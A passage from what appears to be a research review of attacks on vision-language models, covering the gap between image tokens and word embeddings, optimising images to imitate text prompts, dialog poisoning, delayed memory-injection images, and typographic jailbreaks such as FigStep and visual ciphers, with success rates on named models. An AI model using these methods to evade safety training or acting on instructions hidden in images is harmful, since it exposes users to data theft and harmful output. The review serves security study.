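This dispute concerns vectors that LLaVA never compares. LLaVA uses neither CLIP's text encoder nor the final image vector that CLIP matches with captions. Kim and colleagues note that it takes its patch vectors from the image encoder's second-to-last layer instead. A prompt enters LLaVA through the language model's embedding table, so a copied prompt would have to cross a second gap, between projected image tokens and word embeddings. This gap may have quite different causes.

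Several groups have since measured this second gap. In *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026) compared image and text vectors before the language model's first layer, in models including Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and InternVL3. Tokens of the same kind had an average cosine similarity of 0.21, compared with 0.02 between image and text tokens. A linear classifier separated the two kinds without error. The separation also affects the models' behavior. When Hua and colleagues swapped the markers that label the image and the caption, the models still mostly identified the image correctly.

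In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) found an average absolute similarity of 0.06 to 0.08 between image tokens and word embeddings in three LLaVA models. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions would give about 0.01, so the image tokens are slightly related to the words but still nearly at right angles to them. This average over the vocabulary is weak evidence against copying, though, because most words are also nearly at right angles to most other words. The closest word to each image patch is better evidence, and Kim and colleagues found that even this word was a poor match for most patches.

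Cosine similarity also does not measure vector length. Li, Xue and colleagues (2025) measured it in *The Unseen Bias*, at the point where the vectors enter the language model.

| Model | Average length of an image token | Average length of a word embedding |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 40.0 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 56.9 | 0.86 |
| KimiVL | 4.8 | 0.85 |
| GLM-4.1V | 4.6 | 0.80 |

An image token that pointed in exactly the same direction as a word would still behave differently if it were much longer. Each layer rescales its input before computing an update, so at first the layer would treat the two alike. But it adds the update to the original vector, and a long vector turns less than a short one. Li and colleagues give the angle $\theta$ by which the vector $h$ turns as

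$$\tan\theta = \frac{C\sin\varphi}{\|h\| + C\cos\varphi},$$

where $C$ is the length of the update and $\varphi$ its angle to $h$. An update of length 1 at right angles turns a word embedding of length 1.08 by 43 degrees, but an image token of length 40 by only 1.4 degrees. The formula assumes that all tokens receive updates of similar size. In the models that Li and colleagues tested, image tokens did change direction more slowly than text tokens, especially where the difference in length was large. A copied prompt would thus begin to diverge from the original within a layer or two unless the attacker matched the lengths as well.

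### Are image tokens really unlike words?

Some findings, however, suggest that image tokens have much in common with word embeddings. *BASIC* (2025) describes a test in which researchers replaced every image token in LLaVA-1.5 with the nearest word embedding and asked the model to describe the picture. The descriptions lost some detail but still matched the pictures well. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) sorts image tokens into three groups. About 60% lie near the centre of the word embeddings and carry information about the particular image. The rest hardly vary from one image to another, and removing them doesn't harm performance. Fan and colleagues also found that the words nearest to the image tokens often included the correct names of objects in the picture.

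These results show that image tokens tend to be closer to relevant words than to irrelevant ones, but not that an image token can take the place of a chosen word. The replacement test in *BASIC* discards the difference between an image token and its nearest word, whereas an attacker has to eliminate that difference. Fan and colleagues also used a lenient criterion, counting an object as found if its name was among the five nearest words for any one of an image's hundreds of tokens.

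In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the mixed results. They judged whether the words closest to an image token described the corresponding part of the picture. When they compared image tokens with the embedding table, the results depended strongly on the language model. Between 34% and 62% of image tokens had a fitting word in models built on OLMo, but fewer than 20% did in models built on Qwen2. The low Qwen2 figure is consistent with the unrelated strings that Kim and colleagues found with Qwen2.5.

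The researchers then compared the same tokens with the vectors that the language model computes for words in the context of a sentence. Averaged over 15 VLMs and all the layers they examined, 68% of image tokens had a fitting match, against 32% with the embedding table. Image tokens that had only just entered the language model were most similar to words from roughly its eighth to sixteenth layers. The projector apparently learns to produce something like the meaning of a word in a sentence, which the language model normally computes only after several layers. If so, the right-hand side of the collision equation is wrong, because it is an entry in the embedding table and the projector didn't learn to produce such entries.

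The gap may narrow inside the language model, but a high similarity score between image and text vectors deep in the model doesn't mean that an image has turned into a prompt. Kim and colleagues found that the model's layers gradually make image tokens more word-like, and the usual measures of similarity rise with depth. Wang, Wang and Ding (2026), in *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models*, show that these measures are unreliable. In 13 VLMs with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, they replaced the image tokens with random vectors of the same lengths. The models' accuracy on questions about images fell by 38 to 50 percentage points, yet the similarity scores hardly changed and were sometimes higher for noise. Much of the apparent agreement comes from the model's weights, which push every vector towards the same few directions regardless of content. Some real convergence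 may still take place, since a finer measure showed that real images overlapped with text in several directions, while noise overlapped mainly in one.

### Which gap prevents copying?

The gap inside CLIP does not explain the failure well, because attackers can cross it. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (Zhang, Jha and colleagues, 2023), which Bagdasaryan co-wrote, altered images so that ImageBind mapped them to almost the same vector as a text the attacker chose. The altered images were closer to their target texts than real images are to their own captions. Classifiers built on ImageBind then assigned them the attacker's label more than 99% of the time, at ordinary perturbation budgets.

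This is also a collision between an image and a text, but it differs from the one that failed because the target text had passed through ImageBind's own text encoder, which summarizes it in one vector. A model that receives the altered image responds as though the picture showed what the text describes. It doesn't receive the text's tokens, and an instruction may be lost when it is compressed into the subject of a picture.

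The gap inside CLIP still somewhat affects how well attacks work. In *Jailbreak in pieces*, Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023) attacked LLaVA and LLaMA-Adapter V2 with images that imitated chosen vectors in CLIP's space. Imitating the vectors of other images succeeded significantly more often than imitating the vectors of texts, probably because the projector was trained only on image vectors, so its output for a vector from the text region is hard to predict.

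Closing the gap inside CLIP would not make copying possible either. Krojer and colleagues also trained projectors for DINOv2, a vision encoder trained without text. DINOv2 has no text vectors, so it has no such gap, yet most of its projected image tokens still resembled fitting words in context without being copies of entries in the table. The second gap depends on what the projector learns and can arise without contrastive training.

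Success seems to depend on whether encoded inputs can reach the target. In *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), the attackers first tampered with the projector so that one small region of its space triggered a chosen response. They defined that region using encoded inputs from one modality, then steered inputs from other modalities towards its centre. In most combinations on PandaGPT and NExT-GPT, this worked more than 95% of the time, despite the gap between modalities. The attack requires a victim to install the altered projector, so it is weak evidence about ordinary models, but it shows that steering a vector towards a reachable target is not the difficult part. Nobody has shown that encoded inputs can reach a row of the embedding table.

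### The same effect from different vectors

A picture can still have much the same effect as a word without matching its embedding. Venhoff and colleagues asked models factual questions about landmarks and other subjects, either naming the subject or showing a picture of it. They counted only pictures whose subject the model could identify. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 19% correctly from pictures, while the language model it was built on answered 30% correctly from names. Gemma-3-12B scored 40% either way, even though Gemma 3 is among the models in which Hua and colleagues could separate image tokens from text tokens perfectly. Its developers trained it on images and text together, and it evidently learned to draw the same knowledge from two quite different sets of vectors.

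Bailey and colleagues similarly distinguish two ways an adversarial image can imitate a prompt. It can do so "intensionally", by having nearly the same vectors as the prompt, or "extensionally", by making the model respond as it would to the prompt. Only the first requires the attacker to reach particular points in the embedding space.

An attacker can use image tokens that correspond to no word, and these can hold things that a single word cannot. Fan and colleagues found that one image token can carry an object's identity, colour and shape, together with writing on it. The gap between image tokens and word embeddings therefore prevents an attacker from copying a prompt into an image, but also allows inputs that no prompt can express. A defence developed only on text-token embeddings may not detect these inputs.

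## How can an image be optimised to act like a text prompt?

After failing to copy a prompt's embeddings into an image, Bailey and colleagues looked for an image that makes the model reply as it would to the prompt.

### Behaviour Matching

Their general method is called Behaviour Matching. The attacker describes the wanted behaviour as a function $B$ that assigns a reply to every user request $c$. For an advertisement, $B(c)$ is the same sentence whatever the user asks. For an attack that steals private data, it is a command that emails the user's own text to the attacker. The attacker then uses projected gradient descent to find the pixel values $x$ that solve

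$$\min_{x} \sum_{c \in C} \mathcal{L}\big(M^{force}(x, c, B(c)),\, B(c)\big),$$

where $C$ is a set of requests, $M^{force}$ gives the model's predictions for each token of the wanted reply, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy between those predictions and the reply.

The superscript stands for teacher forcing, which means that the model predicts each token as though it had already produced the earlier target tokens. Without it, if the model began with an apology, its next tokens would belong to a different sentence, and comparing them with the target would give little information about how to change the image. In actual use, the model continues from its own output, so an image can still fail on the first token even if the model predicts every later one well under teacher forcing.

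The sum over many requests is meant to make the attack universal. Bailey and colleagues attacked a LLaVA model built on Llama-2-13B-Chat, training on 52,000 instructions from the public Alpaca collection and testing on 1,000 others. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, one image made the model reply with an exact sentence to 99% of the new requests. Another made it copy the user's text into a correctly formed email command 73% of the time. Both attacks failed every time at 2/255.

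### The prompt as teacher

Some behaviours are hard to write down as examples. Suppose an attacker wants a model to answer as though the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome. They would need a large set of questions with consistent false answers about nearby rivers, landmarks and so on. But a short text prompt stating the false fact makes the model produce such answers itself, so Bailey and colleagues used the prompted model as the source of examples:

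$$B_p(c) = M(I,\; p \,\|\, c).$$

Here $I$ is an ordinary image and $p \,\|\, c$ is the prompt followed by the user's request. In Prompt Matching, the model processes each request twice, once with the prompt and once with the adversarial image in its place, and the attacker adjusts the pixels until the two outputs agree. This resembles knowledge distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, except that the image changes instead of the weights.

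The optimisation matches the model's probabilities for every token in its vocabulary, not just the text of its reply. Most requests have nothing to do with the Eiffel Tower. For example, the model gives the same answer with or without the false fact when asked for the capital of the United States, so the text contains no information about the prompt, but the probabilities may still differ slightly.

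In a hypothetical example, a user asks for the name of a European city, and the model considers only three cities.

| | Paris | London | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability with the image so far | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Probability with the text prompt | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Direction of change if the target is the reply's text | +0.40 | −0.30 | −0.10 |
| Direction of change if the target is all the probabilities | −0.10 | −0.05 | +0.15 |

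The most likely reply is "Paris" in both cases. With a cross-entropy loss, a gradient descent step changes each token's score in proportion to its target probability minus its current probability. The prompt makes "Rome" more likely, and so does a step towards the whole distribution, whereas a step towards the word "Paris" with a probability of 1 makes "Rome" less likely. Such small differences can add up over tens of thousands of requests.

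Bailey and colleagues support this reasoning with earlier findings on distillation, but they did not test how an image trained on reply texts alone would perform. They also strengthened the signal by adding 30,000 requests to the Alpaca instructions, each asking the model to repeat the previous sentence. A prompted model would presumably respond by restating the false fact. These requests made up more than a third of the training set, and we don't know how well the method would work without them.

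### The Eiffel Tower in Rome

The test used 20 new questions whose answers depend on whether the tower stands in Paris or Rome. The researchers started from a picture of a French village and judged the replies by hand.

| Input | Replies consistent with the false fact |
|---|---|
| Text prompt | 100% |
| Image, no limit on changes | 85% |
| Image, budget 64/255 | 70% |
| Image, budget 32/255 | 40% |
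| Image, budget 16/255 | 10% |
| Image, budget 8/255 | 5% |
| Image, budget 4/255 or less | 0% |
| Unaltered image | 0% |

When given the best image and asked which river runs beside the tower, the model answered the Tiber. The image therefore conveyed some of the prompt's meaning, including consequences that the prompt did not state, rather than only making the model repeat one sentence.

With only 20 questions, 17 correct answers are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 62% to 97%, and the experiment covered only one false fact and one model. Still, the decline with smaller budgets is too steep to be chance, and it shows the main loss in moving from text to images. On the same model, a budget of 8/255 was enough to force a fixed sentence almost every time, but it conveyed the false fact in only one answer out of 20. A false fact has to change some answers in the right way and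 leave others alone, which evidently takes much larger changes to the image than forcing the same sentence for every request. At 64/255, each pixel value can move by a quarter of its full range, which a viewer would probably notice.

The image is also less portable than the prompt. Anyone can paste the prompt into another model, but in informal tests the false-fact images worked only on the models they were made for.

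### Example answers without a prompt

Prompt Matching can hardly do better than its prompt, because the image is trained on the model's replies to that prompt. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, avoided this limit by taking the example answers from a different model. They asked ChatGPT to slant its answers to questions about a picture, for example with a positive tone, a political bias or an added advertisement, and trained a perturbation to make the target model give those answers. They compare the result to a soft prompt, a set of adjustable vectors that developers place in a model's input to steer it. An outsider who can't insert vectors into someone else's model can still supply an image that produces them.

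The tests covered twelve goals on MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, with a perturbation budget of 32/255. In 25 of the 36 combinations of goal and model, the image achieved the goal more often than a written instruction did, though sometimes by only a point or two. LLaVA answered in Spanish 21% of the time with the image and 1% of the time with a written instruction to do so. The written instruction worked better for a positive tone, succeeding 68% of the time against 41% for the image.

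Zhang and colleagues conjecture that training on image descriptions had suppressed some of the language models' abilities and that the images restored them. The comparison also favoured the images, which had been optimised on 40 answered questions about the same picture, while each written instruction was a single unoptimised sentence. These models were also poor at following instructions, so the result may not apply to better ones.

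This method also addresses the loss of the picture's own content, which is an obstacle to copying a prompt. The example answers were about the picture, so the model could still discuss it. ChatGPT judged about 96% of the replies relevant to the question and the original picture. *Phi* (2025) describes a related method in which the attacker trains on pairs of replies, one with the preference they want and one without. The attacker can also train a single perturbation to add to many different pictures.

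Newer models can also pick up quite general behaviour from an image. *SKILL.PNG* (Seeth, Kempkes and colleagues, 2026) used the technique to improve models at tasks such as question answering and travel planning, optimising images on correct answers. It compared these images with written instructions refined by another AI system. Across four models, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, and four benchmarks, the images were significantly better in 9 of 16 cases. The images took up 64 or 256 image tokens, while the written instructions averaged roughly 900 to 2,000 text tokens. In travel planning, one Gemma 4 model scored 25% without help, 41% with the refined text and 62.5% with the image.

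However, the images did not beat the refined text in any of the tests of calling software tools. They also combined badly with other instructions. When Seeth and colleagues added a written skill to an image optimised without it, travel-planning scores were 16 to 26 points lower than with the image alone. Images optimised with a written skill already in place worked well with it on three of the four benchmarks. People routinely join text prompts together, but an optimised image seems to depend more on the context in which it was made.

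### Making the model write the instruction

Bagdasaryan and colleagues found a way to turn the instruction back into ordinary text. Their image forces the model's first reply to contain the attacker's instruction. A chatbot receives the earlier conversation again with each new question, so from the second question on, its input includes the instruction as real tokens with ordinary embeddings. They call this dialog poisoning. If $x_1$ is the user's first question, $x^I$ the image, $w$ the forced reply and $x_2$ the next question, the second reply is

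$$y_2 = \theta(x_1 \,\|\, x^I \,\|\, w \,\|\, x_2).$$

The image only has to make the model output one fixed string, which Bailey and colleagues' results show is much easier than conveying a general behaviour. That string then steers the model's later replies. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried two kinds of forced reply. One imitated the marker that opens a user's turn, so that the instruction appeared to come from the user, but a chatbot's software may filter out such markers. In the other, the model announced that it would follow the instruction, as if it had decided to.

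With LLaVA and PandaGPT, this made the model talk like a pirate or keep mentioning cows while still describing the picture correctly. The paper gives only examples, without success rates, and sets no limit on how much the images can be changed. The attack also has an obvious weakness, since the user can read the instruction in the first reply. After that, its success depends on how well the model follows instructions and keeps track of the conversation.

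Later work removed the visible first step. In *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*, Schlarmann and Hein (2026) rely on the image also staying in the conversation. They optimise it to produce both a normal answer to the user's first question and a chosen message when the user later raises a particular topic, such as which shares to buy. During optimisation, they vary the length of the conversation between these two replies.

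With a budget of 8/255, the attack succeeded on some images for every goal tested on Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5. Some messages appeared after more than 25 unrelated turns, although optimisation had used at most eight. An attempt counted as successful only if the message appeared when the conversation reached the right topic, and not before. By this measure, a version trained on a single question and reply, like the attacks of 2023, failed almost completely beyond the first turn. Qwen3-VL was generally more resistant than Qwen2.5-VL. Each image still carries one fixed message for one topic, so it is closer to a delayed forced reply than to a general text prompt.

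### Aiming at the vision encoder

All these methods need the weights of the whole model, because the gradient has to pass from the reply back to the pixels. Shayegani and colleagues need only the vision encoder. They choose a target vector $H$ in the encoder's space and change the image until its own vector is close to it:

$$\min_{x} \|H - E(x)\|_2,$$

where $E$ is the encoder. Since LLaVA and LLaMA-Adapter V2 use versions of CLIP, which OpenAI has published, the attacker doesn't need to touch the language model at all.

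Shayegani and colleagues made jailbreaks this way by splitting a harmful request in two. The text is a vague question about "the objects in the image", and the image supplies the harmful subject. They compared four kinds of target vector: CLIP's encodings of a text, a picture of written words, a picture of objects, and a picture with both. Three people judged the replies.

| Target | Success on LLaVA | Success on LLaMA-Adapter V2 |
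|---|---|---|
| Encoded text | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Picture of words | 84.9% | 60.4% |
| Picture of objects | 84.9% | 60.8% |
| Picture of words and objects | 87.0% | 63.3% |

A picture of words worked about as well as a picture of objects, so words could serve as a target, but only when the image encoder processed them as a picture.

The undisguised target pictures also produced harmful replies, because the models' safety training did not carry over to harmful subjects shown in images. The high rates therefore don't mean that optimisation itself broke that training. Optimisation hid the subject from people and image filters. It did this well for things that can be photographed, such as weapons, but less well for abstract subjects. A picture of the words "identity theft" worked when shown openly, but the disguised version failed.

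An optimised image conveys what a prompt is about much better than what it tells the model to do. Shayegani and colleagues disguised pictures of four short commands, including one to talk like a pirate, and asked the models to read the text in the image. With the usual randomness in its replies, LLaVA followed the commands in 0% to 21% of attempts. With randomness almost removed, the rates ranged from 3% to 79%. LLaMA-Adapter V2 never exceeded 12%. The researchers point out that CLIP learned mainly from pictures of real objects, and that the language models learned to describe images rather than follow instructions in them. Even when the picture of a command was undisguised, LLaVA often read the words without acting on them.

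Matching another picture is still practical on recent models. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) uses this approach to make Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL mistake one object for another with perturbation budgets of at most 4/255. The attack compares image tokens as they enter the language model. For Qwen3-VL, it also compares the extra image vectors that the model adds in its first layers.

In one case, even aiming at a prompt's word embeddings had an effect. Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *An Image Is Worth Ten Thousand Words*, wanted images that make replies as long as possible, which takes up the operator's time and money. They first searched for a short text whose embeddings have this effect when repeated to replace all the image tokens. They then altered photographs, within 8/255, so that each image token pointed in a direction closer to that of the corresponding embedding.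 This second step requires the encoder and the projector but not the language model. On LLaVA-1.5, BLIP-2 and Qwen2-VL, all 100 altered photographs produced replies that reached the 1,024-token limit. Replies to the original photographs had averaged 108, 8 and 158 tokens, respectively.

Random noise of the same size had no effect, so the direction of the change mattered. But an endless reply is an imprecise target, because nothing in it has to be correct. An image could disturb the model in roughly the same way as the text without conveying the text's meaning. Making an image convey a false fact or a detailed instruction would be a much harder test.

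### From an image back to words

Pixels are easier to search than words, so an attacker might also work in the opposite direction, optimising an image and then translating it into text. Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM-Jailbreaking by Introducing Visual Modality*, did this to attack Llama-2-7B-Chat, which accepts only text. They used MiniGPT-4, which adds a vision encoder and a projector to that model, and optimised an image to make it begin its answers to harmful requests with agreement. They then found several of the nearest word embeddings for each resulting image token and drew words at random from these lists to make many candidate texts to append to a request.

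Niu and colleagues report a slightly higher success rate for the texts than for the images they came from, at 85% against 80% on new requests of the same kind, although we would expect rounding to words to weaken the attack, as it did in the example with "cat" and "lamp". GCG averaged 75% in the same tests and took 11.2 hours to find a text, compared with 0.37 hours for the new method. The new method saves less time if the attacker first has to train a projector for the target model, which was unnecessary here because MiniGPT-4 already existed.

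The result does not rule out that rounding weakens the attack. Niu and colleagues say that each text has only some chance of working and that using several together raises the success rate. If each of five texts worked 30% of the time, independently of the others, at least one would work 83% of the time, so the combined success rate could be high even if each conversion lost much of its effectiveness. The experiments also lack a comparison with texts converted from an unoptimised image, which would show how much the optimisation contributed.

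Their explanation is that CLIP's training on images and captions keeps the image tokens close to real words. As evidence, they report an average cosine similarity of 5.02 between the image tokens and the words that replaced them, compared with 0.47 for vectors optimised without an image. Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so the first figure must be an error or a different quantity. The explanation also fits poorly with measurements on other models, where the nearest word embedding is often a bad match for an image token.

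Directly optimised vectors were less successful after conversion, working about 34% of the time on average, and PEZ again failed completely. So restricting the search to vectors that some image can produce may help. But the success of the converted texts depended heavily on the tokenizer's vocabulary. Texts made with Llama 2's tokenizer never worked on ChatGLM-6B, while those made with ChatGLM's own tokenizer worked in 15% to 43% of cases, depending on the kind of request.

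### How the methods compare

An attacker's choice among these methods depends on how much of the target they can inspect and on what they need to convey.

| Method | Access needed | What is matched | What survives | Known limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Matching (Bailey and colleagues) | Whole model | Output probabilities after the text prompt | Most of a false fact and its consequences | Weak at small budgets; tied to one model in informal tests |
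| Example answers (Zhang and colleagues) | Whole model | Answers with a chosen slant | Tone, language or an added message, along with the picture's content | Worse than written instructions for some goals |
| Dialog poisoning (Bagdasaryan and colleagues) | Whole model | A fixed first reply | The full instruction, as text | Visible to the user; no measured success rate |
| Encoder targets (Shayegani and colleagues) | Vision encoder only | The encoder's vector for another picture | Subjects that can be pictured | Fails with encoded text; weak for instructions |
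| Image back to text (Niu and colleagues) | Language model with an added vision encoder | An agreeing reply, then the nearest words | A jailbreak in text form | Loss per text unknown; depends on the tokenizer |

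## What happens when the prompt is written in the picture?

Optimising an image usually requires the weights of the target model, or at least those of its vision encoder. An attacker who has neither can use a typographic attack, which needs no gradients. The attacker writes the prompt as text in a picture and relies on the model to read it.

In 2023, many models read too poorly for a prompt written in a picture to work. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried this on LLaVA and PandaGPT without success. *Seeing the Threat* (2025) reports that LLaVA could not accurately transcribe pictures of text, although its image tokens often contained fragments of the right words. Newer models read much better. *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak* (Song, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that turn long documents into pictures because a page can need fewer image tokens than word tokens.

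### What drawing keeps and what it changes

A prompt written in an image keeps its wording, so any model that can read the text can recover its meaning, whichever vision encoder the model uses. The attacker therefore needs no surrogate model. But people can read the text too, which is a drawback if the attacker wants to hide the instruction from the user.

When the prompt is written in the picture, the model receives it as image tokens instead of word tokens. A patch of the picture may contain half a letter or parts of two lines, so the model has to recover the letters and their order from the layout. The attack also requires the model to treat the writing as an instruction rather than as part of the scene, so attackers usually add a typed sentence that refers to it.

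Resizing can make text in an image illegible before the encoder processes it. LLaVA-1.5's encoder accepts images 336 pixels wide, so a screenshot 1,344 pixels wide shrinks to a quarter of its width, and letters 16 pixels high become 4 pixels high. A person may easily read text in the original screenshot that is too blurred to read in the resized image the model receives.

### The same question, typed and drawn

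Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, gave seven VLMs the same questions as typed text and as pictures of text. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell from 93.6% with typed text to 30.7% with pictures, and InternVL3-8B's fell from 78.0% to 42.5%. InternVL3.5-8B scored 95.3% both ways, and GPT-5.2 scored 95.8% with typed text and 96.5% with pictures.

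Misreading explains little of these losses. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 94.8% when it first transcribed the picture and then received its own transcript as typed text. Sun and colleagues examined more than 4,000 errors and found that models wrote answers 5 to 19 times shorter when the question came as a picture, often skipping the working. Qwen2.5-VL-32B's score fell from 94.9% to 4.5% when the instruction was typed instead of included in the picture with the problem, although the model had to read the same problem in both cases.

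The choice of font changed accuracy by up to 47 percentage points, and a handwriting font lowered it the most. Most models could handle pictures at half the original resolution, but their accuracy fell sharply at lower resolutions. Pictures of real documents reduced accuracy much less than artificial ones. On questions about scientific papers, all five models tested did better with images of the pages than with the extracted text, perhaps because their training included many such pages.

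*VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 30 models on typed and drawn versions of 1,500 questions. On the drawn versions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1.6 points lower, Qwen3.5-122B 4.1, GPT-5.2 11.7 and InternVL3.5-241B 13.7. The much smaller MiMo-VL-7B-RL lost only 0.3 points, so size alone does not close the gap. Unlike Sun and colleagues, Liu and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the models' poor perception of the writing.

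The two studies' results differ even on the same model. On knowledge questions from the MMLU collection, GPT-5.2 lost 1.4 points in Sun and colleagues' test and 13.0 in Liu and colleagues'. Rendering and test settings can evidently matter as much as the model, so any single comparison of typed and drawn attacks calls for caution.

If models answer harmless questions less accurately when the text is in an image, we would expect adversarial prompts to be less effective there too, unless models' safeguards are also weaker for text in images. Attacks that don't have to overcome a refusal may need little more than legible writing. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (Chen and Ghadiyaram, 2026) shows that on-screen and spoken words can make a model mistake a cat in a video for a horse. In *Walking the Embedding Space*, Jica, Verberne and colleagues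 (2026) attacked systems that answer with images from a private collection. They report that the attacker lost "close to nothing" by moving the malicious instruction from the typed query into the picture.

### FigStep

A jailbreak has to overcome a model's refusal. *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023), the best-known typographic jailbreak, rewrites a forbidden question as the heading of an unfinished list, draws the heading in a picture, and adds a harmless typed request to complete the list.

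Gong and colleagues tested FigStep with 500 questions on six open VLMs: two versions of LLaVA-1.5, three of MiniGPT-4, and CogVLM. They judged the replies by hand and counted a question as a success if any of five attempts produced a forbidden answer. FigStep succeeded on 82.5% of the questions on average, compared with 44.8% when the questions were typed as plain text.

The gain depended on how often the model refused typed questions. On the MiniGPT-4 built on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the success rate rose from 23.8% to 82.6%. On the one built on an early version of Vicuna-13B, which had little safety training to get around, it rose only from 83.4% to 85.2%. CogVLM's increase from 8.2% to 87.0% is misleading because its low starting rate came mostly from handling questions without a picture badly. It often replied that the image did not contain the information.

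A smaller test with 50 questions separates the effect of the picture from that of the rewording.

| Input | LLaVA-1.5-13B | MiniGPT-4 (Llama 2) | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question, typed | 32% | 18% | 10% |
| All of FigStep's words, typed | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| Plain question, drawn, with a typed request to answer it | 0% | 26% | 4% |
| FigStep | 92% | 90% | 82% |

Putting the question in an image without rewording it lowered the attack's success rate on two of the three models. Rewording it but keeping it as text raised the rate on LLaVA and, somewhat, on MiniGPT-4. FigStep beat the same words typed as text by 32 percentage points on LLaVA and 60 on MiniGPT-4, which is the fairest estimate of what the image added. The appearance of the writing also mattered. A different image of the same words reduced the success rate on MiniGPT-4 from 72% to 22%, as judged by a language model.

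FigStep also raised the attack success rate on two commercial models, from 18% to 34% on GPT-4V and from 28% to 48% on GPT-4o. According to OpenAI, GPT-4V had a tool for detecting harmful writing in images. A variant of FigStep that split the writing across several images reached 70% on GPT-4V and 62% on GPT-4o.

FigStep now succeeds much less often on most leading models, though not all. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) reran the attack on six models from 2025 and 2026, counting the best of five attempts. It succeeded 3.8% of the time on GPT-5.2 and about 10% on Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but 45.9% on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 49.1% on Qwen3-VL-235B. The average was 22%. They used a different set of requests and automatic judges, so the fall from 82.5% is only a rough measure of progress.

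### Codes, substitutions and riddles

Azulay and colleagues' own attacks do not show the harmful request openly. They devised four classes of visual encoding and tested them on requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful tasks:

- A visual cipher replaces the words of the request with symbols and supplies a key.
- Object replacement puts a harmless object in a scene that implies a harmful one.
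- Text replacement changes a revealing word on something like a book cover and leaves the surroundings to suggest the original.
- Analogy riddles make the model infer the missing concept.

In all four attacks, the typed text tells the model to work out the hidden meaning before carrying out the task. Each attack also has a text-only version. The table gives success rates in percent. Whether the text or image version succeeds more often varies by model.

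| Model | Cipher, text | Cipher, image | Replacement, text | Object replaced in image | Word replaced in image | Riddle, text | Riddle, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.7 | 40.9 | 8.1 | 4.1 | 12.9 | 39.6 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3 | 97.5 | 58.8 | 52.0 | 32.8 | 67.9 | 52.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 8.2 | 16.9 | 11.5 | 14.4 | 24.5 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8 | 86.2 | 29.5 | 35.6 | 51.5 | 51.6 | 29.6 |
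| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.9 | 87.4 | 39.0 | 41.1 | 58.1 | 62.3 | 38.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.1 | 14.5 | 19.0 | 45.6 | 48.6 | – | 6.3 |

Azulay and colleagues conclude that safety training on text does not automatically carry over to images. Their abstract highlights the cipher on Claude Haiku 4.5, which succeeded almost four times as often in pictures as in text. The results in the full table are more mixed. The image version did better in 11 of the 23 available comparisons, and the text version did better in 12, including all five with riddles. With the cipher, the two versions were within about 8 points of each other on every model except Claude Haiku 4.5.

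The cipher comparison is the most informative, because both versions divide the request into words in the same way and add the same kind of decoys. The replacement attacks are less closely matched, since a sentence and a generated scene may give different clues. Azulay and colleagues found that models misread the visual riddles more often than the written ones, and suggest that such attacks may grow stronger as visual reasoning improves.

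Three language models judged the replies by majority vote, and two of them, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, were also targets. All three agreed in 84.3% of cases. Only 3.8% of their disagreements were between refusal and full compliance, so judging errors are unlikely to explain the largest differences.

### Do optimised suffixes survive?

A more direct test is to take texts that attackers developed for language models and put them in images. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) did this with 1,000 adversarial prompts from the SALAD-Bench collection. They rendered each one as black text on a white background and added a neutral typed instruction to follow the prompt in the image. They tested three of the four models with the provider's guardrails turned off.

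Typed prompts succeeded more often than prompts written in an image on every model, even at the best font size. The success rates were 35.6% for typed prompts and 7.7% for image prompts on GPT-4o, 46.6% and 21.6% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 85.0% and 75.5% on Mistral-Large-3, and 48.9% and 48.2% on Qwen3-VL-4B. The results also differed by the kind of prompt. GCG prompts contain an optimised, mostly meaningless suffix. TAP uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite a request in readable prose, and GPTFuzz varies existing jailbreak templates.

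| Kind of prompt | GPT-4o, typed / drawn | Claude Sonnet 4.5, typed / drawn | Mistral-Large-3, typed / drawn | Qwen3-VL-4B, typed / drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 76.4% / 4.9% | 59.4% / 11.4% | 95.6% / 74.7% | 71.6% / 72.9% |
| TAP | 71.2% / 38.4% | 51.2% / 19.2% | 84.0% / 80.0% | 58.4% / 56.8% |
| GPTFuzz | 50.0% / 0.0% | 24.2% / 12.9% | 67.7% / 58.1% | 33.9% / 38.7% |
| Other jailbreak prompts | 10.1% / 2.2% | 42.8% / 21.0% | 82.8% / 73.7% | 39.3% / 37.5% |

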